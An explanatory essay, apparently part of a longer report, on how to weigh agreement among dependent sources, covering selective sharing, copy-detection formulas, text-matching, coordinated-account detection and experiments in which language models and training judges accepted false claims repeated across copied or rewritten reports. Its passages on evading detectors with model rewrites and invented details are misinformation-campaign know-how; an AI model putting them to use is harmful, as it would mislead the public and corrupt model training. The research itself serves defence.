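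Much of this is compatible with Goldman's argument. Followers who would have rejected a bad guru or a bad argument are more likely to agree when the claim is true, which is his condition for their agreement to add evidence. Suppose Barnett's second student copies the first but corrects half of the mistakes and introduces no new ones. Their agreement then justifies about 91% confidence, compared with 83% if the second student copies blindly and 96% if the two work independently.

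The remaining dispute is whether people can be entirely rational and still count as one source. Barnett gives a convincing example in which they do. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by a rule that is right 90% of the time. They never misapply the rule, and they may all have discovered it separately. If they all say a chicken is male, a listener should be 90% confident, just as if only one of them had said so. In Barnett's account, opinions are completely dependent if someone who knew how people formed them could have predicted with certainty that they would agree. If a hundred residents used test kits with the same manufacturing fault, their opinions would be dependent in this sense even if they had never met.

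Dependence between sources can also make their agreement stronger evidence. Barnett considers two reliable contrarians who disagree whenever they can. They never both choose the same wrong answer, so when they agree, they must be right. If a water company and a campaigner who disputes its claims whenever possible both say the water is contaminated, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two independent residents.

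Kelly (2011) argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that if enough reliable people examine the same evidence and independently reach the same conclusion, their agreement can outweigh the evidence itself, even in the unlikely event that they all made the same mistake. Without independence, Kelly thinks, the number of people who agree matters little. Kelly's example is that the intellectual case for Islam would be no stronger if birthrates in Muslim countries had been twice as high. According to *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, a majority whose members depend on each other can even be less reliable than its individual members, which could happen if most of them followed one badly informed leader.

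### Selective sharing

Someone who chooses which reports to pass on can mislead people without copying, inventing or falsifying anything. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) illustrates this with the tobacco industry, drawing on work by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. In 1953, researchers reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancer. The heads of six US tobacco companies hired a public relations firm and, in 1954, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. The committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research and questioned the rest, although the industry's own studies had already linked smoking to health risks. Some of the research it supported was sound. Wilhelm Hueper's work, for example, correctly linked asbestos to lung cancer, which helped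 the industry by drawing attention to another cause of the disease.

Weatherall and colleagues built a simulation to see whether selective sharing alone could mislead policymakers. In it, scientists compare treatment A, which works half the time, with treatment B, which works slightly more often, say 55% of the time. The scientists don't know whether B is better or worse. In each round, those who favour B test it, share their results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers start out sceptical of B, run no tests and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and sends the policymakers only those that make B look worse than A.

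Every result is genuine, but many point the wrong way by chance. In a trial with ten patients, a treatment that works 55% of the time has about a 26% chance of working for fewer than five of them. Under many settings, the scientists became more than 99% confident that B was better while the policymakers became nearly certain that B was worse.

Weatherall and colleagues describe the process as a tug of war. On average, a policymaker's confidence in B after each round is

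new confidence = old confidence × *Y*ₛ × *Y*ₚ

where the scientists' factor *Y*ₛ is always above 1 and the propagandist's factor *Y*ₚ is always below 1. If their product is below 1, policymakers become more wrong the longer the scientists take to agree. They do better when they consult more scientists, when B's advantage is larger, and when trials are larger. With 1,000 patients in each trial, fewer than one trial in a thousand would make B look worse. Adding more scientists doesn't necessarily help. If each policymaker still listens to the same number, the additional scientists may simply give the propagandist more misleading results to send.

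A propagandist can also run its own trials and hide the unwelcome results. With 1,000 patients, the most effective plan is to run 1,000 one-patient trials and publish only the roughly 450 failures. But sharing other people's results is often more effective, and it is also cheaper and less risky.

In a simulation by Weatherall and colleagues, policymakers sometimes received the same result twice, once from a scientist and once from a propagandist. Preventing this reduced the propagandist's influence, especially over policymakers who consulted many scientists, but the outcome was similar. Deduplicating a corpus would probably also help without solving the problem.

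The simulated policymakers' one mistake is to treat the propagandist's results as a random sample. A reader who knew that the propagandist would find and send some unfavourable result whether or not B was better should give such a result an *L* close to 1. Weatherall and colleagues suggest this kind of adjustment as a possible defence, but warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can lead to lasting polarisation. They use the simulation to show that selective sharing can work, and rely on the historical record for evidence that it did work for the tobacco industry.

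Selection can mislead even when nobody intends it to. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. Policymakers who relied on this journalist still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than those who saw all the results or two chosen at random.

In a town of 50,000 people, an activist could probably find a hundred with stomach trouble in any given week, even if the water was clean. If each of them wrote a page about it, all the pages could be sincere and separately written. They would not be coordinated inauthentic content, and a tool for detecting copies would not flag them. To judge whether the pages were evidence of bad water, a reader would need to know how many residents the activist had asked and how many would normally be ill. The same problem arises when a water company publishes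 only its cleanest samples.

### Close communities

Discounting for dependence seems unfair to close communities. Members of a small religious group, a fishing village or a patients' association may have the same teachers, read the same texts and live through the same events. If a hundred of them count as two sources while a hundred strangers count as nine, they could reasonably object that the method penalises them for being a community.

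Part of this objection is about misuse of the formula. The correlation *r* measures whether people's errors tend to coincide, and people can agree closely without making the same errors. If a hundred villagers each saw dead fish on the shore, they agree because the fish were there, and each is a separate witness. Their reports are dependent only to the extent that they could all have made the same mistake, for instance by blaming a factory on one person's word. A developer who estimated *r* from how similar their wording or opinions are would discount their reports too heavily.

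Members of a majority may also have shared teachers and texts. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who observed that philosophers of his generation split largely by where they had trained. Almost all of those trained at Oxford accepted that the distinction between analytic truths (which hold because of what words mean) and synthetic truths (which do not) was important, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected the distinction. Kelly concludes that Cohen should sharply discount the numbers on both sides as evidence. A student who follows a good teacher may be right more often than someone who works alone, but the student's belief adds no further evidence to the teacher's.

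If *r* is the same for everyone, the discount reduces the weight of large groups far more than that of small ones. At *r* = 0.1, a community of 100 people counts as 9.2 sources and a majority of a million counts as just under 10. The risk for a minority is that an analyst will assign it a higher *r* after noticing its single scripture or leader but overlooking the school textbook from which a million other people learned.

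The discount also applies only to evidence that a claim is true, not to evidence that people believe it. If a hundred parishioners oppose draining the reservoir because their minister said it would kill the fish, they count as one source on whether the fish would die but as a hundred opponents of the plan, like the neighbours who signed a shared letter.

Many contested questions are partly about values, such as whether clean pipes are worth a higher water bill. The effective number does not clearly apply there, because there is no independent fact to measure anyone's errors against. A developer who stored only the effective number would lose the information needed to describe such a disagreement. Keeping a separate count of believers would preserve that information, but it would not help a community whose factual testimony was correct and whose independence the developer had underestimated.

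## Finding copied and rewritten text

The correlation *r* between sources' errors determines how much evidence a hundred pages provide, but a developer usually has to estimate *r* from the pages themselves. Sources that copy from one another tend to repeat the same mistakes and words, and researchers have developed ways to detect both.

### Shared mistakes

*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) compares looking for copied mistakes to checking a multiple-choice quiz for cheating. Two good students will share many right answers without copying. But each question has several wrong answers, so two students who keep choosing the same wrong one have probably copied.

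Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this reasoning into a formula. Suppose two sources answer the same questions, each of which has one true answer and *n* false ones. An independent source gives a false answer with probability ε, its error rate, and is equally likely to choose any of the *n* false answers. A copier takes each answer from the other source with probability *c*, the copying rate, and otherwise answers independently. Before comparing answers, the analyst assigns a probability α that the two sources are dependent.

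Two independent sources both give the true answer with probability (1 − ε)². They both give one particular false answer with probability (ε/*n*)², and there are *n* false answers, so they share a false answer with probability ε²/*n*. They differ with the remaining probability, *D*. If one source copies from the other, its copied answers always match, and its other answers match as often as an independent source's would. The last column is the probability under copying divided by the probability under independence, for ε = 0.2, *c* = 0.8 and *n* = 10.

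| Result for one question | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true answer | (1 − ε)² | *c*(1 − ε) + (1 − *c*)(1 − ε)² | × 1.2 |
| Same false answer | ε²/*n* | *c*ε + (1 − *c*)ε²/*n* | × 40.2 |
| Different answers | *D* | (1 − *c*)*D* | × 0.2 |

If the sources share *t* true answers and *f* false ones, and differ on *d* questions, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds, α/(1 − α), by one of these factors for each question. Simplifying the fractions and converting the odds into a probability gives

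P(dependent) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − α)/α) × ((1 − ε)/(1 − ε + *c*ε))ᵗ × (ε/(*cn* + ε − *c*ε))ᶠ × (1/(1 − *c*))ᵈ]

A shared false answer is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared true one. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists.

| Scientist | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
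| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

Only source 1 is right about everyone. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, and source 5 introduced an extra error. A simple majority vote therefore gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong.

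With a prior α of 0.2, the odds that two sources are dependent start at 0.25. Sources 3 and 4 share two true answers and three false ones, which raises the odds to 0.25 × 1.2² × 40.2³, or about 23,000 to 1. Source 5 differs from each of them on one answer, but the odds that it is dependent on either are still about 3,900 to 1. Sources 1 and 2 share three true answers and differ on two, so the probability that they are dependent is 0.017.

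An analyst usually doesn't know in advance which answers are true, so Dong and colleagues alternate between estimating dependence and estimating truth until the chosen answers stop changing. The first round leaves open which answers are true, because otherwise a heavily copied answer could win immediately, and its copiers would then seem to share only true answers. Each source's vote counts in proportion to the probability that it gave the answer independently. In their calculation, which uses somewhat different settings, three sources give Washington about 1.25 votes as Halevy's employer, while two give Google 1.85. The procedure identifies every employer correctly except Carey's, and it gets Carey's right too if it gives more weight to sources that seem accurate elsewhere.

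### Why honest dissenters look like copiers

Suppose the five questions instead concern the reservoir dispute, and a developer takes the majority's answer to each as true. Two residents who agree with the majority on everything share five accepted answers, and with the same settings the formula gives a probability of 0.38 that they are dependent. Two other residents share two accepted answers and three rejected ones, like sources 3 and 4, so the formula puts their probability of dependence above 0.999, even though they may never have met or read each other's pages.

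The formula allows only two explanations for the dissenters' agreement, copying and coincidence, and its assumptions make coincidence very unlikely. It treats dissenters as making random mistakes, choosing among ten wrong answers. Actual dissenters may agree because they saw the same dead fish, or because they are right and the majority is wrong. If the developer accepted the dissenters' three answers instead, their probability of dependence would fall to 0.38, and the probability for the two residents who agreed with the majority would exceed 0.999.

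This also affects the vote. Under Dong and colleagues' discounting method, any number of dissenters with this pattern would count for at most 1.25 votes, while people who shared the five accepted answers could count for up to 3.26. The discount would then help confirm the majority answers that produced it. The method can favour the majority when a developer supplies the majority's answers as the truth or when the procedure settles on them, though the employer example shows that it does not always do so.

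Dong and colleagues suggest dropping the assumption that all false answers are equally popular. The chance that two mistaken sources agree is then the sum of the squared shares of the false answers, instead of 1/*n*. This correction is too small. Even if every dissenter would choose the same rejected answer, the formula still gives the two residents a probability of dependence of about 0.96, because it assumes that each of them rarely departs from the accepted answer.

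Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Data Fusion*, give each source its own accuracy. If we give each of the two residents the 60% error rate that their answers imply, and allow only one rejected answer per question, the probability falls to 0.81. Much of the remaining probability comes from treating the questions as unrelated. Someone who thinks the water is contaminated will probably also think the company's tests are unreliable and the council should act. If we count the three rejected answers as one because they follow from a single belief, the probability is about 0.60 even at the original error rate.

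Another extension by Dong and colleagues replaces the true-or-false verdict with a probability. A developer who gave the two sides even odds on each disputed question would then calculate the same probability of dependence for both pairs of residents. This seems fairer on a contested question, though it does not explain why either pair agrees. Berti-Equille and colleagues warn that similar answers to a few political questions may reflect a common belief system rather than direct influence. Questions of value may also have no false answers for sources to share.

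A developer could also ignore the disputed answers and look for shared errors that nobody would defend, such as a misspelt street name or a wrong date for a council meeting. Two residents might sincerely agree that the water is contaminated, but they are unlikely to give the same wrong date for a meeting by chance.

### How well the method works

Dong and colleagues tested their procedure on book listings from 877 online bookshops. For 100 books whose covers they checked, majority voting found the right authors 71% of the time. Discounting likely copies raised this to 83%, and weighting sources by accuracy as well raised it to 87%.

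*Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) reports mixed results for a similar method. On flight times and gates, where inaccurate sites often copied from one another, the method was right 94.3% of the time, against 86.4% for majority voting. On stock data it did slightly worse than voting, at 89.2% against 90.8%. It had treated figures very close to the truth as wrong, so sites that shared them looked like copiers. Honest dissenters could also be mistaken for copiers if a developer is too quick to call their answer false.

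Li and colleagues also tested a method that learned from the data how popular each false answer was, without looking for copying directly. On the flight data it was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 86.8% for a version that assumed all false answers were equally likely. On the stock data it was slightly worse than that version.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that looking for shared mistakes becomes ineffective when sources copy from a good one. If the water company's press release is correct, its 850 reprints won't share mistakes copied from it, so this method will find little evidence of copying, even though the reprints add almost nothing to the original.

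Shared mistakes can also arise without copying. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2015) notes that separate programs that extract facts from web pages can make the same mistakes because they use similar rules. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), language models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were especially similar between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Agreement among such models should therefore count as weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources, even if none copied another's answers.

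### Shared wording

A program can look for copied wording without information about which claims are true. It usually begins by splitting each page into shingles, which are overlapping runs of words. "The reservoir water is safe to drink" contains three five-word shingles: "the reservoir water is safe", "reservoir water is safe to" and "water is safe to drink". The Jaccard similarity of two pages is the number of distinct shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles that appear in either.

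Changing one word in the middle of a 100-word page usually alters five of its 96 shingles. The two versions then share 91 shingles out of 101, a similarity of 0.90. Changing every fifth word alters every shingle and reduces the similarity to zero, even if a reader would barely notice the difference.

A collection of 200,000 pages has about 20 billion pairs to compare. MinHash, which Andrei Broder described in 1997, makes each comparison much faster. A hash function assigns every shingle a number that is effectively random, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each page. Each shingle in the two pages' combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number. The pages' smallest numbers match if that shingle appears in both, so the probability of a match equals their Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with, say, 64 hash functions and uses the share of matches to estimate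 the similarity.

A further step, locality-sensitive hashing, avoids most of the comparisons. It usually divides each page's 64 numbers into groups and compares only pages that have all the same numbers in at least one group. The program can then join similar pages into clusters. If page A resembles B and B resembles C, all three enter the same cluster, even if A and C are less alike.

Developers use these techniques to remove near-duplicates from a training corpus. Investigators can use text matching to search a corpus for known propaganda, such as Chinese state media articles.

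### How much news is copied

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, applied this approach to 200,000 English-language news articles that 6,877 outlets published between 2017 and 2019. They compared the first 2,000 characters of each article, using five-word shingles and a similarity threshold of 0.6. This linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share was probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so left out many matching copies.

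Metales and colleagues labelled 150 of the linked pairs to find out why the articles matched. In 52 pairs, both outlets had run the same news agency story. Another 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were other syndicated material, 8 reproduced the same press release or statement, and 1 came from an aggregator. The remaining 27 were errors caused by standard text such as login pages and paywall notices. Removing lines that appeared in at least 20 articles eliminated most of these errors but lost seven genuine matches. An AI assistant drafted the labels. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts and agreed every time on whether one article depended on another or on a common source.

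Most of this copying is ordinary journalism. A newspaper that pays for an agency story and credits the agency isn't deceiving anyone, so the 18.9% is not an estimate of manipulation.

### Copies in new words

Metales and colleagues tested the program on 200 articles, imitating a newspaper's usual edits by removing the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text. The program linked 92% of the edited versions to their originals. They then had three language models each rewrite the same 200 articles while keeping every fact, name and number. The program linked none of the 600 rewrites to their originals.

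So if a firm used a language model to reword its invented residents' complaints, text matching would probably miss them.

Metales and colleagues tried to catch rewrites by looking at names, dates and figures, which a rewriter often leaves alone. Their entity-novelty test extracts the set of named entities and quotations from an earlier report, *E*(*o*), and from a later one, *E*(*r*). The novelty of the later report is

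*N* = (number of items in *E*(*r*) that are missing from *E*(*o*)) / (number of items in *E*(*r*))

The test flagged the later report as a copy if its novelty was below 0.4. If eight of the ten names, figures and quotations in a second article about the reservoir appeared in the first, its novelty is 0.2 and the test flags it. A reporter who had interviewed other residents would probably add enough new names to pass.

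The test caught between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, depending on which model wrote them. It wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of articles that reporters had written independently about the same event. When Metales and colleagues told a model to add a few invented names and figures, the test still caught 74% of the rewrites. Quotations added nothing useful, and a measure based on entities alone did about as well.

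The test flagged only 11 of 63 pairs of articles that journalists had written from a common source, or 17%. A journalist who works from a press release usually adds some names and figures, so the article looks new even when its main claim comes straight from the release. The other measures that Metales and colleagues tried didn't separate these articles well from independent reporting either. The test also ignores what an article says about the people it names, so it doesn't distinguish "the minister confirmed the leak" from "the minister denied the leak", which contain the same entities.

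Related sources can have even less wording in common. Several medical papers may report different results from one clinical trial, each in its own words. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes how language models that check medical claims give such papers too much credit. Comparing the texts may not reveal the connection, but a database that links papers to registered trials can.

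### What language models make of copies

Metales and colleagues also tested whether language models would mistake copies for confirmation. They showed four models short news reports about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The models could know about these people only from the reports. Without any report, no model accepted more than 1% of the false claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three differently worded reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they have one source |
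|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The figures are the shares of 80 false claims that each model accepted. Llama 3.2 and phi4 were much more likely to accept a claim after seeing three copies, and telling them that the copies had one source made no significant difference. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet, so its answers seemed to depend on the number of outlets. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly all the claims after a single report, so copies could hardly increase its share.

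With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every false claim about the invented people, but also every true one. Three copies of a report should count about as much as the report itself, yet the model had accepted 64% of the false claims after a single unlabelled report. Metales and colleagues conclude that it took the note as a warning. Requiring the models to answer either true or false exaggerated the effect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could also answer "unsure", it gave that answer for every claim with the note, and for 89% of the false claims after a single report.

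Newer models can do much better if the prompt explains how the reports are related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports, three from each of two sources. The prompt stated how reliable each report was and how correlated reports from the same source were. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source should count as 1.702 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 weighted them as 1.700 and GPT-6.1 Sol as 1.702. Of the smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them too much weight, at 2.640, and GPT-6 Luna gave them too little, at 0.672.

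Telling the stronger models to count each source only once could make their answers worse. When reports from the same source had independent errors, all three reports were useful evidence, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol still followed the instruction, and their typical error rose from almost nothing to about 21 percentage points. Shao and colleagues gave the models exact figures for the dependence between reports, which nobody has for ordinary web pages.

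### Showing one report per chain

Another approach is to remove the copies before a model sees them. Metales and colleagues simulated a small language model that kept training on claims from a news stream. A second model, the judge, decided which claims to accept for training. The stream contained 500 true claims and 171 false ones, and each false claim appeared in one original report and ten copies. The judge saw either every report or only the earliest in each group of linked copies.

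With one report per chain, the share of false claims that the judges accepted fell from 57% to 33% for phi4, from 56% to 35% for Llama 3.2, from 75% to 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 63% to 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges also accepted slightly fewer true claims, with an average drop of at most 4.2 percentage points.

Simple counting rules did badly in the same simulation. A rule that accepted any claim with three reports let in every copied falsehood but only a quarter of the true claims, because most true claims had appeared in fewer places. Requiring two separate chains still let in 57% of the falsehoods. The detector had an 8% chance of missing each copy, so it had a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of missing at least one of ten. A single missed copy looked like a second source, so a campaign could improve its chances by sending more copies.

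Metales and colleagues repeated the experiment by inserting the claims into 15,084 real news articles and running both detectors on them. When a language model had rewritten the articles, phi4 accepted 67% of the falsehoods if it saw every report and 14% if it saw one per chain. The figure was 34% if the rewriter had also invented details. For plain copies, the share fell from 57% to 9%, but that test was partly circular because the same text detector had found those chains.

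Removing the copies lowered acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 had relied on repetition to accept both true and false claims, so it rejected both more often without the copies. A judge like this would also reject more sincere claims that spread mainly through reprints.

### Agreement without copying

Detecting copied and rewritten text did not help when two outlets agreed to publish the same falsehood without copying each other. In the test on real articles, phi4 accepted 62% of these false claims when given every report and 61% when given one report per chain. The rule requiring two chains accepted 99% of them. The outlets had written their own articles, with different wording and details, so the detectors had almost nothing to link.

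Looking for shared mistakes might not help either. A developer would first have to know that the claim was false, and the outlets might report honestly on other matters. Suppose two outlets give the same false answer to one question, the same true answers to two others, and different answers to two more. With the settings used earlier, Dong and colleagues' formula gives a 0.37 probability that the outlets are dependent, slightly less than for the two residents who simply agreed with the majority.

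Dong and colleagues found a related weakness when they simulated groups of falsifiers competing with 25 ordinary sources. Even 1,000 falsifiers that copied everything from one another could not get one false answer accepted. But four were enough if their leader was right about everything else and the others filled in about a fifth of their answers at random. Getting five false answers accepted took more than 700 falsifiers of this kind, so the method is much better at stopping a group that promotes several false answers than a group that promotes only one.

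Metales and colleagues suggest detecting that kind of agreement by looking beyond the articles' wording, for example at who owns the outlets and when each article appeared.

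## Detecting accounts that act together

Social media platforms record which account posted each item and when, so they can find coordination that wording alone would not reveal. If the firm that invented a hundred residents also gave each one a social media account, their complaints about the reservoir might differ in wording, but the accounts might all link to the same obscure blog within minutes of one another, week after week.

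### From shared items to groups

Most detection methods build a coordination network, which links two accounts if they behave alike, even if neither follows or replies to the other. Mannocci and colleagues describe the usual steps, which Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) followed in *Israel-Hamas War on X* to analyse 4.5 million posts by 1.5 million accounts, nearly all from the first ten weeks of the 2023 war.

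The analyst starts by listing what each account shared. Elmas and colleagues used five kinds of item: retweeted (reposted) accounts, hashtags, links, images and words. They ignored any item that fewer than five accounts had used, and any account with fewer than five items. In setting these minimums, they assumed that a campaign is fairly large and busy.

Next, the analyst gives rare items more weight, because thousands of unrelated people may share a popular article. An item's weight for an account is usually the number of times the account shared it multiplied by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that shared the item. Each account then has a list of weights, one for each item. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 0 if they have no items in common and 1 if their lists are proportional.

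Suppose 10,000 accounts discuss the reservoir. Half of them share a newspaper article, and ten share a link to a blog, so the blog link has ten times the weight of the article. If two accounts both share the article and each adds a different link as rare as the blog link, their similarity is 0.01. If they both share the blog link and each adds a different popular article, it is 0.99. Without the weights, both pairs would score 0.5.

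The weighting assumes that people who share something obscure are probably connected. This is true of accounts run by a firm, but also of parishioners who share their parish newsletter. Small communities can therefore look more coordinated than large ones.

Many analysts also count a shared item only if both accounts posted it within a set time. The studies that Mannocci and colleagues reviewed used limits from one second to more than a week. A short limit assumes that operators act almost simultaneously and real people don't, while a long one also catches people reacting to the same news. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, replace the fixed limit with evidence that fades gradually. The strength of a tie between two accounts is

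Σ e^(−βΔ*t*) / (*n* − 1)

where Δ*t* is the time between one account's use of an item and the other's next use of it, *n* is the number of accounts that used the item, and β sets how fast the evidence fades. The sum covers every such pair of uses. If the evidence halves every minute, a link that 11 accounts shared adds 0.05 to the tie when two of them posted it a minute apart, and about 0.0001 when they posted it ten minutes apart. Iannucci and colleagues choose the β that splits the network most cleanly into groups, which assumes that the cleanest groups are the coordinated ones.

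The analyst then discards the weaker ties. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2022), a study of the 2019 British election, Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues kept the strongest 1% of ties and counted every account with such a tie as coordinated. Elmas and colleagues kept only the strongest one in 100,000. Keeping a fixed share of ties produces "coordinated" accounts even in a discussion with no campaign, because some ties are always the strongest. An analyst who sets a strict cutoff also assumes that campaign accounts resemble one another more than friends or fans do. Mannocci and colleagues say that analysts usually choose these cutoffs arbitrarily.

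Finally, the analyst identifies the groups. Elmas and colleagues put accounts in the same group if a chain of remaining ties connected them, so accounts at opposite ends of a chain might have little in common. They kept only groups of at least six accounts and would have missed a firm running five.

### Eleven groups in one war

The method found 11 groups containing 541 accounts. The only ties strong enough to keep came from retweeting the same accounts or using the same words; hashtags, links and images produced none.

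Elmas and colleagues then looked for misleading claims in the 191 posts that at least five accounts in the same group had retweeted. They found 12, all in three of the groups.

| Group's main activity | Misleading posts |
|---|---|
| Retweeting accounts associated with Ayatollah Ali Khamenei of Iran | 6 |
| Retweeting an Indian fact-checking organisation | 5 |
| Retweeting an anonymous Indonesian news account | 1 |
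| Copying a post about an explosion at a Gaza hospital | 0 |
| Copying a Quaker lobby group's appeal for a ceasefire | 0 |
| Copying an appeal for satellite internet in Gaza | 0 |
| Retweeting peace messages from the Ahmadiyya Muslim community | 0 |
| Retweeting Islamic greetings from a Pakistani organisation | 0 |
| Retweeting the Islamist organisation Hizb ut-Tahrir | 0 |
| Retweeting critics of Iran's government | 0 |
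| Retweeting right-wing US commentators and politicians | 0 |

Most of the other groups were engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. A developer who treated coordination as proof of manipulation would have removed the Quakers' appeal along with the false claims.

The count of 12 is uncertain. A language model, GPT 5.2, classified all 191 posts, and one researcher checked only the 12 it flagged, so nobody looked for misleading posts it had missed. The group that copied the hospital post scored zero only because too few accounts had retweeted its posts for them to qualify. It spread the same claim as the Khamenei group, that Israel had bombed the hospital and that posts deleted by Israeli accounts proved it. Half of the 12 posts concern who was responsible for the explosion, and independent investigations still disagree about that. Elmas and colleagues counted such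 posts as misleading because the deletions alone prove nothing, and their definition included contested claims as well as false ones.

The other two claims are clearer. One post said that Shani Louk, a woman abducted in the Hamas-led attack of 7 October, was alive in a Gaza hospital, but she had died during or shortly after the attack. The fact-checking group spread a video that supposedly showed Al Jazeera staging deaths in Gaza, but it showed a student protest in Egypt in 2013.

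Hostile or emotional language did not identify the misleading groups. An automated tool scored the fact-checking group, which had five misleading posts, as less toxic than ordinary users. It scored the Hizb ut-Tahrir group, which had none, as the most toxic. With only 11 groups, a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed. Removing the most active accounts did not help much either. In a simulation, removing the nine accounts that had most often retweeted the misleading posts eliminated 19% of the groups' retweets of them. Removing up to 30 of the busiest retweeters overall did not fully suppress any misleading post.

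None of this establishes which groups were inauthentic. Elmas and colleagues think four of the groups, including those behind the ceasefire and satellite appeals, are consistent with open organising. They think four others, including the Hizb ut-Tahrir group, look more like inauthentic campaigns because those groups mostly retweeted a few accounts and wrote almost nothing of their own. This is weak evidence, since many real people use social media the same way.

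### Learning from campaigns that platforms removed

Researchers can also train a classifier on campaigns that a platform has already identified. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) compared ten campaigns that Twitter had removed with members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academic security researchers and a random set of users. They built daily and weekly coordination networks from each group's activity and trained a classifier on simple statistics, such as the number of accounts and ties.

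They measured the classifier's performance by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are campaigns) and recall (the share of campaign cases that the classifier flags). The score reaches 1 only if both are perfect. The classifier scored 0.98 on new activity from campaigns in its training data and 0.71 on campaigns and communities it had never seen. On the unseen ones, its recall was 0.88 and its precision was 0.60, so about four in ten of the cases it flagged were not campaigns.

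That result came from samples with five campaigns for every 15 examples of ordinary activity. With two campaigns for every 18 ordinary examples, the score fell to 0.40 and the precision to 0.28, partly because the classifier had fewer campaigns to learn from. Some false alarms came from politicians reacting to public events. The classifier mistook members of Congress for a campaign after the 2019 State of the Union address, and British MPs for one on Remembrance Sunday.

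Later papers report much higher figures. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, achieved precision above 0.95 on 49 million tweets from six countries, and found that the usual ways of filtering networks did not work consistently across campaigns. Saeed, King and Huang (2025), in *ALETHEIA*, trained a neural network on who replied to or reshared whom, and it achieved average F1 scores of about 0.96 on Reddit and 0.98 on X.

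These scores don't show that detectors have solved the problem that reduced Vargas and colleagues' score to 0.71. On Reddit, Saeed and colleagues trained on 80% of the accounts around one Russian campaign and tested on the other 20%, so the fair comparison is with the earlier classifier's 0.98 on campaigns it had been trained on. The test on X may have been easier still. Saeed and colleagues built that network from the removed accounts' posts, so ordinary users appeared in it only if a campaign account had replied to, mentioned or retweeted them. The direction of the ties could have largely revealed which accounts belonged to the campaign.

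*Exposing Influence Campaigns in the Age of LLMs* (2022) points out that Twitter's archive of removed campaigns contains only posts by the removed accounts. Researchers have to find ordinary users for comparison, and their choice can bias the results. For example, a political campaign is easy to separate from random users who mostly post about football. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a better dataset, which matches each campaign with users who posted the same hashtags at about the same time.

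Even a good set of comparison users can't correct the labels. A program trained on removals learns to recognise the campaigns that a platform caught and chose to disclose. Accounts from campaigns that escaped may be among the "ordinary" users, in which case the program learns to ignore them.

Methods that need no labels for training avoid this problem, but researchers still use the platforms' labels to test them. Iannucci and colleagues found, using 26 datasets labeled by platforms, that methods relying on one kind of shared item often failed when a campaign used another. For example, counting shared retweets missed campaigns from Iran. Combining four kinds of item was more reliable.

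### Agreement without a campaign

To decide whether two accounts are suspiciously alike, an analyst needs to know how alike the accounts of unconnected people usually are. According to Mannocci and colleagues, the field has no agreed statistical model of uncoordinated behaviour.

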